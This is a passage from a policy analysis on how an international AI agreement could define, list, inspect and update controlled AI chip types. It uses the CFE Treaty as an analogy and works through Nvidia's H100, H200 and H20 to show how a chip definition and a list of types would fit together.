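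Studies of verification have been less specific about chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how governments could check projects that use thousands of "high-end AI chips" for several months. It avoids defining large-scale computing by today's leading chips, because consumer products may match those chips in a few years.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals. They say an agreement has to specify which types of chip to track, but they leave that choice open. Three of the proposals set a computing speed above which a group of chips needs a licence or monitoring. MIRI sets it at the speed of 16 H100s, Miotti and colleagues at 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and Aguirre at 10<sup>18</sup>. If the last two count 16-bit operations, they equal about 100 and 1,000 H100s.

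Neither the MIRI draft nor the study by Baker and colleagues pairs a definition with an agreed list of chip models, and none of the policy categories in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison is such a list. Several works propose registers of individual chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one that would track each chip by a unique identifier from the factory to its destruction. In the MIRI draft, governments would report the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in covered clusters, and update the figures every 90 days. These reports correspond to the CFE Treaty's annual data on holdings, but they don't settle which types of chip belong in the register.

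Scher and colleagues do use an agreed list for training techniques. Large training runs could use only those on a whitelist kept by the coalition's technical body. They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for naming hardware. The treaty limited the displacement of warships and listed by name the ships each navy had to scrap.

### The Protocol's parts applied to chips

The combined scheme below is a construction by analogy with the CFE Treaty. The right-hand column shows which parts have a published source.

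| Part of the Protocol | Version for AI chips | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A TPP threshold for single chips and a total for clusters | US rule 3A090; Scher and colleagues |
| Named list | Chip models, each with its die | New here |
| Type rule | Every product with a listed die counts | New here |
| Exempt variants | Weaker products, by name, if their limits are permanent | New here |
| Exemplar | A reference chip with photographs, part numbers and test results | New here |
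| Duty to notify | Designer and factory report a new type at first production | New here; Scher and colleagues begin monitoring at fabrication |
| Updating body | A technical body adds types; governments agree on exemptions | Body from Scher and colleagues; division of work new here |

Suppose the agreement uses the American threshold of 4,800 TPP for a single chip. A chip would then count if it reached the threshold or belonged to a listed type, unless it was on the exempt list. The owner of a chip that counted would have to register it and keep it in a monitored facility.

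The drafters would have to decide what a "type" of chip is. If they defined it by product name, or by the name of a product generation such as Hopper, the manufacturer could control the scope of the rule through its branding. The die is a better choice because one die design, like the hull of a troop carrier, can serve in many products, and the factory always knows which die it is making.

A rule based on the die would also catch products that nobody wanted to restrict. Nvidia uses its AD102 die in both the L20, a data-centre card for China, and the RTX 4090 gaming card. If the agreement listed the AD102, it would need exemptions for gaming cards, just as the treaty needed about twenty for versions of the M113.

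### One die in three products

Nvidia's H100, H200 and H20 show how a definition and a list would work together. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, confirms that the H100 and H200 each contain one GH100 die. Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* identifies the H20 as a cut-down version of the same silicon.

| Chip | Die | TPP | Memory (GB) | Definition alone | With the type rule |
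|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | GH100 | 15,830 | 80 | Counts | Counts |
| H200 | GH100 | 15,830 | 141 | Counts | Counts |
| H20 | GH100 | 2,368 | 96 | Does not count | Counts unless exempt |

IFP estimates that by the end of 2025 customers had installed about 1.46 million H20s and 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s. Counting the H20s would add 41 per cent to the number of chips that governments had to track but only 6 per cent to their combined speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is a good argument for exempting them.

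The argument against an exemption rests partly on the H20's memory, which lets it run finished models well, and partly on what the die could do if someone removed its limits. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, the H20 has 78 active blocks of processing cores, against 132 in a full H100. It has only 15 per cent of the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so each active block must do this work at about a quarter of the speed of an H100 block. Nvidia has evidently limited the chip in at least two ways, by reducing the number of active blocks and by slowing each one.

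If Nvidia limited the H20 by permanently breaking connections on the die, the chip can never become an H100. If part of the limit is in firmware, the software built into the chip, someone might be able to reverse it. How much can be reversed also depends on the individual die. Tom's Hardware suggests that Nvidia can turn defective GH100 dies into H20s. The faulty circuits in those chips will never work, but an H20 made from a perfect die may contain intact circuits that Nvidia has switched off.

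The treaty's bargain over the MT-LB, which involved welded racks, offers a model for using a definition and a list together. Under a similar rule, an H20 could be exempt only if the list named it and Nvidia had shown the technical body that the chip's limits were permanent.

The exemption should also be limited to the version of a chip that the technical body had examined. Otherwise Nvidia could keep improving the H20 under its old name and the chip would stay exempt. A software developers' list of Nvidia products, in Monjalon (2026), *[PATCH 7/9] gpu/cuda*, has separate entries for the H20 and a version with newer memory, the "H20 HBM3e". Both would count automatically under the type rule, but an exemption for the H20 should not extend to the H20 HBM3e unless the technical body had examined that version too.

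### What an inspector could read from a chip

A CFE inspector could recognise most equipment by sight, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a chip's function is hard to tell from the outside. An exemplar for chips would therefore need much more than photographs.

| Evidence | Identifies the GH100 family | Tells H20 from H100 | Tells H200 from H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the module | If genuine | If genuine | If genuine |
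| Part number on the package | With an agreed key | With an agreed key | With an agreed key |
| Die | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Identification code read by software | If unaltered | If unaltered | If unaltered |
| Test of 8-bit arithmetic | No | Yes | No |
| Test of memory size | No | Yes | Yes |

The package, the housing that holds the die and memory, may carry a part number. The analysis firm TechInsights has found such numbers on newer Nvidia products. Its *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) reports a package numbered GB100-886N-A1 containing a die numbered GB102-A01. An inspector who knew only one number might mistake the chip for a different type, so the exemplar's data would have to include both. If Nvidia numbers its Hopper products the same way, a key to the package numbers would probably identify the version without further tests.

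Appearance alone would not help much to tell similar chips apart. The H100 has five stacks of memory and the H200 has six, but Yole Group's *Technology, Process and Cost* notes that the H200 keeps the H100's packaging design.

Inspectors could confirm a chip's family from its die. TechInsights reads die markings, as in *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Floorplan Analysis* (2026), but it takes products apart to do so. Inspectors could do this to a few samples, but not to every chip in a data centre. A marking would also not show which circuits Nvidia had disabled after making the die.

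Software can identify a chip faster. Each chip reports an identification code to the computer it is in, and the developers' list has different codes for the H20, H100 and H200. These codes are not secure, though, and envytools' *GPU chips*, a guide to older Nvidia hardware, explains that settings on the board can change the last few digits. Official names for the codes are also patchy. Monjalon and a colleague had to combine two incomplete databases to match the codes to products.

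A performance test is harder to cheat, but inspectors would have to choose the right one. A test of 8-bit arithmetic would immediately show the difference between an H20 and an H100. Wccftech reports scores of about 249,000 for the H20 and 352,000 for a full H100 on Geekbench, a general benchmark. An inspector who relied on Geekbench would think the H20 was about 29 per cent slower, when it can be 85 per cent slower for AI work.

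Owners could also cheat by slowing a chip down before the test. A standard H100 could not pass as an H20 that way, because it has 80 gigabytes of memory and the H20 has 96. An H200 has 141, so its owner might be able to pass it off as an H20 by limiting its speed and hiding some of its memory. Inspectors would therefore want to load firmware they trusted before testing, and to check the package number as well as the test results.

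### When to report a new chip

Under the CFE Treaty, states reported a new tank when it entered service. The nearest equivalent for a chip is its installation in a data centre, by which time the maker may have shipped thousands more. An agreement could require notice at one of several earlier points.

| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the design | Most time to classify the chip | Exposes secret designs, some of which never reach production |
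| First production | The factory can confirm the report | May include trial batches |
| First sale | Easy to document | Chips are already leaving the maker's control |

If notice of a new chip were due at first sale, governments would have to track down chips already sold. IFP cites an estimate that Nvidia made a million H20s in 2024. At that rate, about 165,000 chips would ship during a 60-day period for updating the list, like the one in the CFE Protocol. Governments would get no notice of some other chips, because companies such as Google design AI chips for their own data centres and need not sell them.

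Chip designers would resist reporting finished designs, much as armies would have resisted reporting prototypes. Designers could send them to the technical body in confidence, but a leak could do them great harm, and the body would waste time on chips that never reached the market.

First production looks like the best compromise. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC takes about three months to make a processor of the H20's kind, and packaging adds more time. If the 60 days began when the factory started on the first batch, they would end about a month before the first dies were ready. The technical body could provisionally classify the chip from its design data and confirm the classification with a test when samples arrived.

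Both the designer and the factory could report the chip, which would make it harder for either to conceal a new type. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes that key firms in the supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of chips from fabrication onwards, a halt to production at any factory where monitoring was not possible, and 14 days' notice and approval before anyone moved AI chips. These measures track individual chips, but the same monitors could notice when a factory started making a new type.

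Makers would also need to report new firmware if it raised a chip's performance. In the treaty's terms, the updated chip would be a new version of an existing type, even though its hardware had not changed.

### How to keep the list up to date

The CFE parties updated their lists by consensus and made little progress. An agreement on chips could give more power to a technical body.

The MIRI draft creates a body that proposes changes to technical definitions. It sits under a council that would at first consist of the United States and China, and either council member can veto the changes. In an emergency, the body's director can immediately change the training limits, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research, but such a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The emergency power does not extend to the definition of an AI chip, so a change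 to the annex would presumably have to follow the ordinary procedure.

Even if the emergency power did cover a list of chips, a government could protect its own manufacturer by waiting for a listing to expire. Suppose the body listed a new Chinese chip that was just below the TPP threshold but shared a die with a much stronger one. China could refuse its approval, and the chip would drop off the list after 30 days.

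Provisional listing would instead put the chip on the list when its maker reported it and keep it there until the governments agreed to remove it. A veto would then prolong the restriction, so a government that wanted the chip removed would have to persuade the others. The CFE Treaty treated new look-alikes on listed hulls this way.

A government might use its veto to keep a rival company's harmless chip on the list. The technical body could reduce this risk by testing the chip within a fixed time and removing it if it neither reached the threshold nor used a listed die. Governments could then veto only exemptions for chips whose dies could in principle do more than the products do.

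The United States and China might still refuse to let officials they do not control make even these decisions. Scher and colleagues give both countries a veto because they think no agreement is possible without both. But the body would have little discretion under this scheme. Any chip above the threshold would count under the definition, with or without a vote, and whether two products share a die is a question of fact. Governments would give up much less control than if the body set the threshold.

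### Where chips differ from tanks

In Europe in 1990, nearly all tanks belonged to armies, and each government could count its own. Few companies make AI chips, but many companies, universities and individuals own them, as do governments. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million have smaller or unknown owners, and include 1.12 million attributed to China. A list of types doesn't help anyone find hidden chips, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

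The best reply is that governments can watch the makers instead. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Watching them would cover future chips, except those from China's own growing supply chain. For chips already in use, a list would at least help honest owners, because a university laboratory, for example, is much more likely to know that it owns twenty H100s than to know their total TPP. This would matter under the MIRI draft, which would give governments 120 days to locate and consolidate all covered clusters.

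Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about every year, so a list modeled on the CFE Treaty's would soon be out of date.

The definition would cover most new chips in the meantime, as the treaty's definition covered the Leclerc tank. The list would also be shorter than the treaty's, which required inspectors in Europe to learn more than 400 items, because only a few companies design leading AI chips. If governments adopted the whole MIRI draft, new designs would become rarer, because it restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips.

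Old chips could be a bigger problem than new ones, because a chip that was safe to exempt one year might not be a few years later. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power that dangerous AI requires, so an agreement would have to lower its thresholds over time. Exemptions could therefore expire after, say, two years unless the governments renewed them.

Unlike the size of a tank's gun, a chip's performance can change with a software update. In 2023 Nvidia advertised a switch that could join up to 256 Hopper chips in one fast network. It now advertises the same switch for only eight. IFP speculates that Nvidia disabled the larger networks in firmware, and thinks Chinese buyers might be able to get them working.

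The type rule is a partial answer, because it classifies a chip by its die and so accounts for abilities that firmware has switched off. Exemptions are harder to verify. Inspectors could see the six welds in an MT-LB, but they could not see whether a limit in an H20 was permanent, and a test would show only how the chip performed that day. They would need design documents from Nvidia, which the company and the American government might be very reluctant to share with China. If inspectors could not get the documents, the H20 should probably stay on the list.

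Although no number of scout cars can replace a tank, enough H20s can match an H100. A company could therefore get around a rule that applies to each chip separately by buying more of the weaker chips, at some extra cost.

The MIRI draft's limit on clusters deals with this quite well. An exemption could free the owner of a single H20 from registering it, but the chip would still count towards a cluster's total. Fourteen H20s in one room would then need monitoring because of their combined memory.

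The same limit could catch people who have nothing to do with AI development. A gaming café with 48 RTX 4090s, all in one place, has slightly more computing power than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues say that chips above the limit need monitoring if their owner could configure them to train or run AI, which is true of these cards. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards out of their analysis. An agreement could exempt the RTX 4090 by name when it is in an ordinary desktop computer, but count it when it is in a server. Inspectors could check this by looking, as they checked whether a troop carrier still had its seats.
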